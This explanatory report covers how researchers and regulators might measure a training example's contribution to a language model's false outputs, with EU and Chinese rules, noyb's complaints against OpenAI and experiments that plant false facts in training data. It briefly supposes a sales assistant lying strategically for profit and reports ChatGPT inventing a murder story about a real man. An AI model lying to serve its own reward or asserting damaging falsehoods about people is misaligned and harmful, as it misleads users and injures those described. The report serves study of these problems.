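# Measuring how much a single bad training example contributes to a language model's false outputs

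## What does it mean for a training example to contribute to a false output?

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text. Some of that text is false, including rumours, outdated figures, deliberate fabrications and jokes that make no sense out of context, and the model will sometimes repeat it. Training data attribution is the field of machine learning that traces a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. A training example is one unit of text the model learns from, such as a web document or a question with its answer. The field tries to estimate an example's contribution, which is the change in the model's behaviour caused by including that example in training.

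Suppose a local engineer designed the lighthouse at Corvane, a small fictional port, but four web pages credit Gustave Eiffel. A company trains a model on a web crawl that includes those pages. When a user asks who designed the lighthouse, the model answers "Gustave Eiffel". Blaming the four pages for this answer has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the model would have answered without them.

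### How a model learns from text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures the model's error, usually as the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a page reads "The designer of the Corvane lighthouse was Eiffel", and the model gives "Eiffel" a probability of 2%. The loss on that token is about 3.9. At 50%, it would be about 0.7.

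The gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's adjustable parameters, usually billions in total. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The training program moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch of text. A document therefore shifts billions of parameters slightly, and later steps partly reinforce and partly overwrite those shifts, so the model contains no separate record of the document.

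Pretraining applies this procedure to text on the scale of the web. Supervised fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller set of questions with example answers, so that the model responds like an assistant. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six open models before and after the stages that follow pretraining, lists preference training before reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 and after it for Apertus.

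The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model family for which the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released every stage, checkpoint and datapoint. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in a middle stage and 45 billion in all later stages. If the Corvane pages are 500 tokens each, the four would make up about one token in three billion of the pretraining text. That share is a poor guide to their contribution, because perhaps only six pages on the web discuss the lighthouse's designer, in which case most of them make the false claim.

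### False, dishonest, lying

The answer "Eiffel" is an error wherever it came from, but whether it is also dishonest, or a lie, depends on facts about the model that we can't learn from the answer alone. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A model that absorbed the Corvane claim and repeats it is honest, because its output matches what it represents as true, but deluded, because that representation is wrong.

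How to ascribe beliefs to a model is an open question, and Evans and colleagues take no strong position on it. They expect a good method to find beliefs that predict the model's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations producing that behaviour. Subject to the uncertainty about beliefs, a statement is dishonest if it contradicts what the model represents as true. The Corvane answer would be dishonest if the model represented the local engineer as the designer but still output "Eiffel", perhaps because the user's question assumed that Eiffel was the designer.

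A human lie usually requires an intention and a speaker who disbelieves the statement. For AI systems, they define a lie as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth, so the system need not disbelieve it. Suppose a booking assistant's training rewarded completed sales, and it names Eiffel as the architect because famous architects sell lighthouse tours. That is a lie in their sense even if the same training has led the model to represent the claim as true. They call this possibility "strategic delusion", and it is one of their reasons for thinking that a rule against dishonesty alone would fall short.

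The distinction matters for attribution because the responsible examples are likely to be in different places. To explain an honest error, one would look for documents containing the claim. The four pages may matter little to a dishonest answer, and more likely sources are fine-tuning examples in which the answer goes along with whatever the user assumed. The sales assistant's lie may come from a reward, with no false document involved. Truthfulness is also much the easiest property to check, since it requires comparing a statement with the world and not inspecting the model's internals. Evans and colleagues propose that a system should avoid falsehoods it could feasibly have recognised as likely false, and they deliberately leave out of this standard why the system produced them.

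### Three choices behind any metric

A contribution is a difference between the real training run and an imagined one. Computing it requires choosing the example or group of examples, the behaviour to measure and the alternative run. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides these choices slightly differently, into the behaviour, the intervention on the example and the training process that follows. Attribution methods often produce incompatible rankings of the same data. Li and colleagues argue that the methods measure different things, and that this is a more fundamental cause of the disagreement than approximation error, which researchers commonly blame.

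Suppose an engineer deletes one Corvane page and trains the model again from scratch. Three pages still carry the claim, so the new model still answers "Eiffel" and the deleted page's contribution comes out near zero. The same is true of each of the other pages. If the engineer deletes all four, the answer may well change. The pages would then have a large effect as a group, even though their individual contributions sum to roughly zero. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that summed document scores do not equal a group effect. Scoring examples one at a time and picking the highest-scoring ones requires little compute, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that it ignores the interactions between them.

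A whole document can also be too coarse a unit. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and co-authors on toxic output from a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores had combined toxic passages, common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the experimenters instead suppressed selected tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell four- to tenfold.

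The behaviour must be defined just as carefully. "The model claims that Eiffel designed the lighthouse" could refer to the loss on that sentence, the probability of the token "Eiffel", the margin between that token and the real engineer's name, or the share of a hundred sampled answers that assert the claim. Most people would care about the last. But many estimation methods need a gradient of the behaviour, a requirement that *Concept Influence* (2026) states explicitly. A yes-or-no judgement of an answer has no gradient, so researchers substitute a differentiable measure, most often the loss.

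The measure used to stand in for the false output can determine which training examples appear responsible for it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions after corrupting some examples with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. Using the same model and data throughout, they tested how well several attribution methods found each kind, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. The methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers when the behaviour was defined by the answer token, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was defined as the loss on the explanation. For the mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better. One simple gradient method scored 0.60 with that loss and 0.24 with the answer's lead over its strongest rival.

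Training on even a plain false claim can affect several behaviours. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts gave an inflated count of arson arrests. The models continued to state that people were arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated count, so an auditor who tested only for the number would have missed the remaining effect.

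The contribution also depends on which alternative training run is used for comparison. The engineer could delete the Corvane pages, give them less weight, or replace them with corrected versions. A model trained without the pages might decline to answer, or guess. A model trained on corrected pages might name the local engineer, which would make the original pages look more harmful by comparison. Matlin and colleagues insist that an estimate for one of these actions does not support a conclusion about another. Li and colleagues showed that removing an example and increasing its weight produced different rankings of the training data. They used an image classifier simple enough for exact calculation, so approximation error could not explain the difference.

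Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison further because the model generates part of its own training data. Without the four pages, it would have produced different answers in that stage and then learned from them. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts this change in the later data as part of the effect to measure. A developer who instead trains the altered model on the original answers leaves that change out and so measures a different effect.

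*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test close to the Corvane case in which all three choices are explicit. The test corrupts a fact in the training data, for instance by changing Italy to Canada. It then removes the examples that an attribution method ranks highest (ten per entity, an arbitrary number), retrains the model on the rest, and counts how often the model still gives the false answer across five rounds of test questions.

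### Causing, supporting and resembling

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for "Corvane" and "Eiffel" and find the four pages in seconds. The search shows that the data contained the claim, but not that the model learned it from those pages.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names the two ideas. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the output by containing, paraphrasing or implying it. Contributive attribution finds a training source that mattered to the output, judged against a model trained without that source. A corroborating source need not be in the training data. A fifth page about Eiffel and Corvane, published after training ended, would corroborate the answer just as well as the other four, but it could not have contributed to it. Corroboration also doesn't depend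 on which model gave the answer, since the same pages would support the same answer from a different model.

Worledge and colleagues also distinguish a change in loss from a change in meaning. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source led the model to answer "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original wording could change a great deal while the claim stayed the same. If the model instead answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", it would no longer be making the original claim. For a false claim, the change in meaning is what matters, but existing methods mostly measure the change in loss.

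Resemblance is weaker than either kind of attribution. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that matches a model's answer word for word against 3.2 billion training documents in under five seconds. They warn users against reading the matches as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well methods distinguish documents that support an answer from documents that only resemble it. They trained models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, together with decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but deleted or altered the facts needed for the answer. The best standard search method placed a supporting document in its top ten only 37% of the time, and their own ranker did so 52% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the document caused the answer.

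It is hard to tell from the term "training data attribution" what a method measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a feature that retrieves passages similar to the output, and the feature's developers state that they do not estimate the effect of removing an example.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave a finished 8-billion-parameter model one further training step on a chosen passage and measured the change in the probability of a fact. Sentences that state the fact raised its probability by 0.52% on average. Sentences chosen by their gradient-based method raised it by 0.90%, although far fewer of those contained the fact. Many influential passages instead strengthened general associations, such as the one between a kind of name and a nationality. These results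 count against the assumption that the passage containing a claim is the one that influences the model most. They do not measure how much any passage contributed to the original model, because adding a step at the end of training is a different intervention from removing a passage before training.

The same researchers looked at 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. The method's top ten passages included one that supported the wrong answer for only 28.5% of these questions, and many of those answers were defensible, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the other retrieved passages matched the question only in part, which suggests that the model was guessing. The Corvane answer could also be a guess. Thousands of accurate pages connect Eiffel with iron towers, and a model that never trained on the four false pages might still produce his name.

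### What is missing

Researchers have many methods for ranking documents, but they have not agreed on how to support a claim such as "These four pages raised the rate at which the model names Eiffel from 9% to 62%, give or take six points."

The scores lack a common unit. Depending on the method, a score is a product of gradients, a similarity between internal states or a count of shared words, and none of these converts directly into a change in how often the model makes the claim. A ranking also has a top entry even when no document contributed much. There is no set threshold either. The definition of attribution by Worledge and colleagues includes a cutoff above which a source counts, but leaves its value open. Better estimates will not settle whether a rise of half a percentage point makes a page responsible, because that is partly a question about responsibility.

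An error bar requires true values to compare the estimates with, and getting those takes a lot of compute. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which used influence scores to find the advice examples most likely to make a model misbehave, notes that the true effect of any given example is unknown without retraining, which takes a very large amount of compute. Preference training is one of the small stages of training, and *GAW-PO* (2026) reports about 40 GPU-hours for one round of it on roughly 209,000 answer pairs. Repeating that round once for each pair, with that pair left out, would take more than eight million GPU-hours, not counting extra runs to check whether training twice on the same data gives the same result.

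In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven models and found little agreement between methods that draw on different kinds of information. The correlation between gradient-based rankings and those based on text similarity was negligible. Agreement might have offered some reassurance in the absence of a reference value. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company facing a complaint about the Corvane answer could run several methods, get a different list of pages from each, and publish the most convenient list.

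## Which laws and rules tie false outputs to training data?

The main rules in the European Union and China do not require a company to find out which training documents caused a false answer. Some apply to the answer, some to the company's training data and some to the records it keeps, so the authorities enforcing them have to measure different things.

| Rule | What it regulates | What an authority or court would have to establish |
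|---|---|---|
| GDPR, accuracy and rectification (EU) | Personal data, arguably including a model's answers | Whether a statement about a person is false, and whether the company took reasonable steps to correct it |
| AI Act, Article 10 (EU) | Datasets for high-risk systems, and the process of preparing them | How far the datasets are free of errors, with no fixed limit |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) (EU) | Disclosure of training sources | Whether the published summary is sufficiently detailed |
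| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Damage from defective products, including software | A defect, damage, and a causal link between the two |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Data, outputs and process | The share of unacceptable items in samples of data and of answers |

### False statements about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires whoever controls the data to keep them accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Neither article mentions language models, and lawyers can argue about whether "the data" in a model means the training documents, the parameters or the answers.

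The Vienna privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that depend on the answer to that question. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the first complainant is a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and noyb says the company refused, saying correction wasn't possible. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him. He had also asked what data OpenAI held on him and where it came from, which Article 15 entitles him to know, but OpenAI told him nothing about either.

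A contribution metric would matter most for that last request. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argues that a company can keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources. With such records, OpenAI could find the pages that mention the complainant, but not tell which of them led the model to the wrong date. Possibly none did, and the model was guessing. Part of noyb's objection is that ChatGPT supplied dates when it should have told users that it lacked the information.

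noyb (2025) filed the second complaint in March 2025 with the Norwegian data protection authority, for a man with no public profile. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The story was false, but it had his home town right, and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one.

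The complaint cites no document containing the story. A journalist whose report the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted in *Norway* presumed that the model lacked information about the man. If that is right, the training data contains no false page about him for OpenAI to delete.

OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search (Euronews, 2025). noyb accepts that the false answers stopped after the update, but both noyb and the complainant still worry that the model retains the false information. A search tool puts correct text in front of the model when a user asks a question, but it does not change the model's parameters. If Article 5(1)(d) applies only to answers, search may have cured the violation. If it also applies to what training left in the model, an authority would have to test the model with search switched off,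 asking the question many times in different wordings and counting the false replies.

noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about the man. Neither step would require anyone to identify which earlier training examples were at fault. noyb also asks for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggests a fine.

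Neither complaint has led to a published decision. Both have gone to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI because the company's EU establishment is in Dublin. The birth-date case reached the commission's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending 19 months after filing. The Norwegian case was also pending in about November 2026, according to noyb. In September 2026 the commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on its five years of supervising AI. The report groups its observations on the technology under six headings, from transparency to automated decision-making, but none covers accuracy.

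In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop mechanism, a company whose main or only EU establishment is in one member state generally answers to that state's authority on cross-border matters. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, before the Garante issued the fine.

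The Garante argued that the violations it punished had ended by that date, and that only continuing ones passed to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority at any time before a final decision. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the merits of a violation to decide who was competent to examine it.

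Because the court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, it did not consider the others. Its full reasons therefore do not decide any question about training data. They became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Even if the fine had stood, it would have settled little about false outputs, because the violations concerned a data breach, the legal basis for training, privacy notices, age checks and an earlier order to run an information campaign. Still, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) pointed out when the court annulled the fine that it had been the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe on the period of ChatGPT's launch.

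### Errors and sources in the data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets a standard for the datasets that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. This legal category includes software for screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness, but a chatbot does not fall into it merely by answering questions. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the data to be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". The Commission's summary above the text leaves out "to the best extent possible", but the summary is not binding.

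Much of Article 10 concerns process. Developers must have suitable practices for recording where data came from, labelling and cleaning the data, stating what they are supposed to measure, and finding gaps. An inspector could check all of that from documents. To check the data for errors, the inspector would have to draw a sample, compare it with the facts and calculate an error rate, but Article 10 sets no maximum rate.

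The words "in view of the intended purpose" rule out some irrelevant errors, such as four false pages about a lighthouse in the data for a system that ranks job applications. But the article treats errors in testing data the same way as errors in training data, even though they do different damage. A false statement in a test set can't have taught the model anything, but it may hide a fault by marking a wrong answer as right. The duty is about the quality of datasets, so a developer could meet or breach it whether or not the model's outputs are true. If missing information caused the false output in the Norwegian case, the completeness requirement is arguably more relevant to it than the requirement on errors.

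Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. Its duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems inside regulated products a year later. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before the first date, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. Legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards, which are still being developed, are supposed to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures and would be the natural place for an error rate or a sampling method.

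Article 53(1)(d) sets a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for the summary. Providers describe the public and private datasets they used, name their web crawlers, give the period of collection, and state whether they used customers' data or synthetic data. They also describe how they removed illegal content.

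For scraped text, the provider lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of data taken from each, or the top 5% if it is a small or medium-sized company, according to PYMNTS. An authority checking this list would measure how much text came from each domain. Even if the four Corvane pages supplied most of what the model learned about the lighthouse, their websites would probably not be listed, because a local history site supplies very little text. A domain's presence on the list would show only that the provider took a lot of text from it.

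The preamble to the EU AI Act says that the public summary of training content should help people with legitimate interests, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights. It also says that the summary should be comprehensive in scope without being technically detailed, so a lack of technical detail is not really a fault. It is uncertain whether the summaries achieve even that purpose. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026, before enforcement began, and found five. None came from the major providers, many of which had released updated models since the template appeared. They also drew up 242 measures of a summary's quality, on points such as clarity, completeness and ease of access, but these do not measure how the data affects the model.

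### Proving that a product caused harm

A person injured by a false output may have a claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

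The only damage covered is death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Harm to reputation is not covered, so the Norwegian complainant could not rely on that alone. The preamble also excludes information as such, including the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. It is hard to predict how courts will apply this to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The case is clearer for software that calculates a dose inside a medical device.

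Suppose such a device recommends ten times the correct dose because its model trained on a table with a misplaced decimal point. The injured patient has no access to the training data. Under Article 9 of the directive, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. It must also presume this if she shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act's data duties might qualify, once they apply.

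The court presumes that a defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect. In complex cases, the court can also presume a defect or the causal link if the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure, and shows that it is at least likely. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

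The directive requires a causal link between the defect and the injury. The patient has to show that an excessive dose poisoned her, which a doctor can do, but she doesn't have to prove anything about the misplaced decimal point. By easing the burden of proof, the legislators made it less likely that a court will need to trace an output to a document. The exception would be a claim against whoever supplied the table, because the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if that component made the whole product defective, and a component can be intangible. If a court accepted a dataset as a component, somebody would have to prove that the device would not have given the wrong dose without that dataset. Attribution researchers try to estimate this kind of leave-out comparison.

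### Counting bad items in China

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical requirements for both data and outputs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but according to the introduction, it supports the official filing and registration of services able to shape public opinion. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

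Before collecting any data, a company takes a random sample from each proposed source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must not collect from that source. After collection it samples again, and it must not train on a source above 5%. The company must then filter all the remaining data. The standard sets no minimum sample size for the two sampling checks.

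An appendix gives reference methods for assessing the filtered data. Assessors review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also check at least 10% of the data with keyword searches or classification models, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable. The data must pass both tests.

To test outputs, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people judge the answers and when software does. Another test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

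Very little of this concerns ordinary falsehood. The 5% limit applies mainly to 29 of the 31 risks, which include subversion, discrimination, breaches of copyright, damage to someone's reputation and the spread of "false and harmful information". Inaccurate content is one of the two risks left out, and the standard defines it narrowly as gross conflict with scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion in sensitive services such as medical information. The limit would therefore cover a false murder story but not a page crediting Eiffel with the Corvane lighthouse.

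The standard has more detailed accuracy rules for the smaller datasets that people label by hand to teach a model particular tasks. Companies must check a sample from every batch and redo the labelling if they find inaccurate content. They must also use technical measures to reduce errors in the model's outputs generally, but the standard sets no target.

The data and output figures are also independent of each other. A company whose data pass at 98% may still find that 15% of the answers are unacceptable. It would fail the output test, and the standard recommends more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety problems that turn up in service. The standard does not require the company to identify which data produced the answers. Sampling could not reveal this anyway. A check of 4,000 items measures a 4% share to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for a limit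 on shares. But if the collection holds a billion documents, the chance that the sample includes even one of the four Corvane pages is about 1 in 60,000.

### How much does a document have to matter?

Authorities could fully enforce every one of these rules without learning how the Corvane pages affected the model, and they may not need to know. Someone defamed by a chatbot wants the statement to stop, and a rule about outputs can require that while letting the company decide how to do it. Similarly, food inspectors can close a kitchen without identifying the ingredient that made people ill. On this view, attribution is a tool for engineers that the law doesn't need.

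That works as long as the law requires only a result, but the GDPR requires reasonable steps, and whether a step is reasonable depends partly on what it would achieve. Suppose the false claim were about a living person and the model repeated it in 62% of its answers. If training without four particular pages would reduce the rate to 9%, an authority could reasonably expect OpenAI to leave them out of its next model. If the rate would fall only to 61%, removing them would achieve almost nothing, and the authority should ask for fine-tuning or a filter instead. At present, OpenAI and a complainant could dispute those figures, but neither could cite an accepted way to calculate them.

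The GDPR, the AI Act, the directive and the Chinese standard do not specify how large an effect a page must have on an answer to count as responsible for it, or whether a company that knew about such an effect would have to act.

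## How is a model's tendency to err or lie on a topic scored?

The contribution of the four Corvane pages depends on which score the engineer uses, and errors and lies need separate scores. For errors, the main candidates are the probability the model assigns to the false answer compared with the true one, how often it asserts the falsehood, and how often decisions that rely on the fact go wrong.

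### Log-odds

The log-odds of a false answer against the true one, measured in nats, are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(p_false / p_true). A value of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value means the true one is more likely.

Suppose a model trained without the Corvane pages completes "The designer of the Corvane lighthouse was" with the local engineer's name 60% of the time and with "Eiffel" 0.006% of the time. The log-odds of "Eiffel" against the engineer's name are ln(0.0001), or −9.2. After training with the pages, the probabilities are 40% for the engineer and 36% for "Eiffel", and the log-odds are −0.1. The odds have risen 9,000-fold, but the engineer's name is still more likely, so a model that always outputs its most probable answer gives users the right name in both cases.

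An engineer who checked only the top answer would put the pages' contribution at zero. If a fifth page then added another 0.2 nats, the false answer would become the top answer, and the engineer would attribute the whole effect to that page. But most chatbots sample their answers, and with sampling the first four pages already raise the frequency of the false answer from about one reply in 17,000 to more than one in three.

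Log-odds show such changes early and are differentiable. But they compare only two named answers, so they don't show when a model starts crediting a third person. Longer names also tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Tian and Rizoiu correct for this by averaging the log-probability over each answer's tokens. In their direct probe, a model fails on a fact if the false answer has a higher average than the true one.

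### False assertions

Researchers measure the rate of false assertions by giving the model many prompts and labelling its answers. An answer can name both the true and the false candidate, or neither, so the labels must be chosen carefully. Tian and Rizoiu use six labels, including ones for abstentions and self-contradictory answers. Two people who did not know how each model had been trained labelled 660 answers about capital cities and agreed on 656.

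The rule for counting false answers can matter more than the choice of labeller. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on false capitals for 12 countries, then asked it to name each capital. When they counted only replies that gave a bare city name, they found one false answer in 12. When they also counted complete sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", they found six in the same replies. When they changed the prompt to ask for a sentence, the model gave 11 false answers. A model trained on the true capitals gave none under either prompt, so the contribution of the false statements was 8, 50 or 92 percentage points, depending on the counting rule and the prompt.

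Log-odds do not reliably predict these assertions. For 10 of the Llama model's 17 false answers, the true capital had scored higher than the false one on the same question. None of the three models compared gave a true answer when the false capital had scored higher. Each result comes from a single training run.

Researchers also have to decide how to score abstentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. It would therefore look worse than Mythos 5 if only incorrect answers were counted, but its net score, correct minus incorrect, was about the same.

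### Wrong decisions

People often use a model's knowledge indirectly, as when a travel agent's software picks a tour. To measure errors in such indirect use, Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight city cards, including a country's true capital and a false one. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program always uses the same rule, so its pick changes only if the model's answers change.

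Each model had two copies trained on the same text, except that the added statements named the true capitals for one copy and false ones for the other. Each target country had 1,000 such statements. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing true statements with false ones, not of deleting the false ones. No game appeared in the training text. The table gives averages over five seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run).

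| Model | Direct probes favouring the false capital, after false training | False card picked, after true → false training | Right card picked, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
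| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Between 95.8% and 100% of direct probes favoured the false capital, but training on the false statements raised the share of games in which the program picked it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. In the two smallest models, the false statements also made up about 35% of the text in this round of training, far more than a rumour would make up in a web crawl.

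The game's design explains some of the gap. The correct answers for the true and false capitals differ on four of the seven questions, and the false capital usually wins only if the model's answers match it on at least three of those four. But most of the gap appears earlier, when the form of the question changes. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the falsely trained 0.5B model gave the answer that fit the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained models.

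Counting picks of the false capital still understates the harm. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. A model that answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin can lead the program to pick a third city. In the 0.5B model, the errors appear to come from the altered fact. Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions whose answers differ for the two capitals, and rose slightly on questions with the same answer for both. This may not be true of Gemma, which got worse at both kinds of question in a separate run at a lower dose.

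The model passed the direct probe on some facts but still made wrong decisions that depended on them. At 500 false statements per country, the 0.5B model preferred the true capital on the direct probe in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital. Between two truthfully trained models with different seeds, picks changed this way on only about three boards.

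This happens because the probe turns a continuous margin into a pass or a fail. The average margin between the false and true capitals moved from −18.4 to −0.15 nats per token among the facts that passed, much as in the Corvane example, and from −16.4 to +0.30 among those that failed. The facts that passed had moved further, but they passed because they started further from zero. When the two capitals score almost equally, a change of wording can plausibly change the answer. Still, the margin poorly predicts which decisions will change. Its correlation with the number of changed decisions ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across models, doses and runs, and each correlation covered only 11 countries.

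A false fact may also affect an answer only if the model states the fact before answering. Tian and Rizoiu asked 1.5B-parameter models trained on false capitals 231 questions about the currency or continent of a country's capital. Only one reply matched the false city when the models gave just the answer, compared with 63 when they had to name the capital first. For example, one model named London as the capital of France and then gave the currency as the pound.

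Further training on the truth can repair the direct answer without repairing the decisions. In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5B model on false statements that completely replaced the true ones, then trained it on the correct facts. It preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons in every run, yet the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A model with no false training scored 88.4% after the same correction. The result comes from three runs, and a version that had kept the true statements alongside the false ones retained most of its accuracy after correction. The result is still relevant to noyb's request that OpenAI fine-tune its model until it gives accurate results about the Norwegian complainant, because an authority that checked the repair with direct questions could miss this kind of damage.

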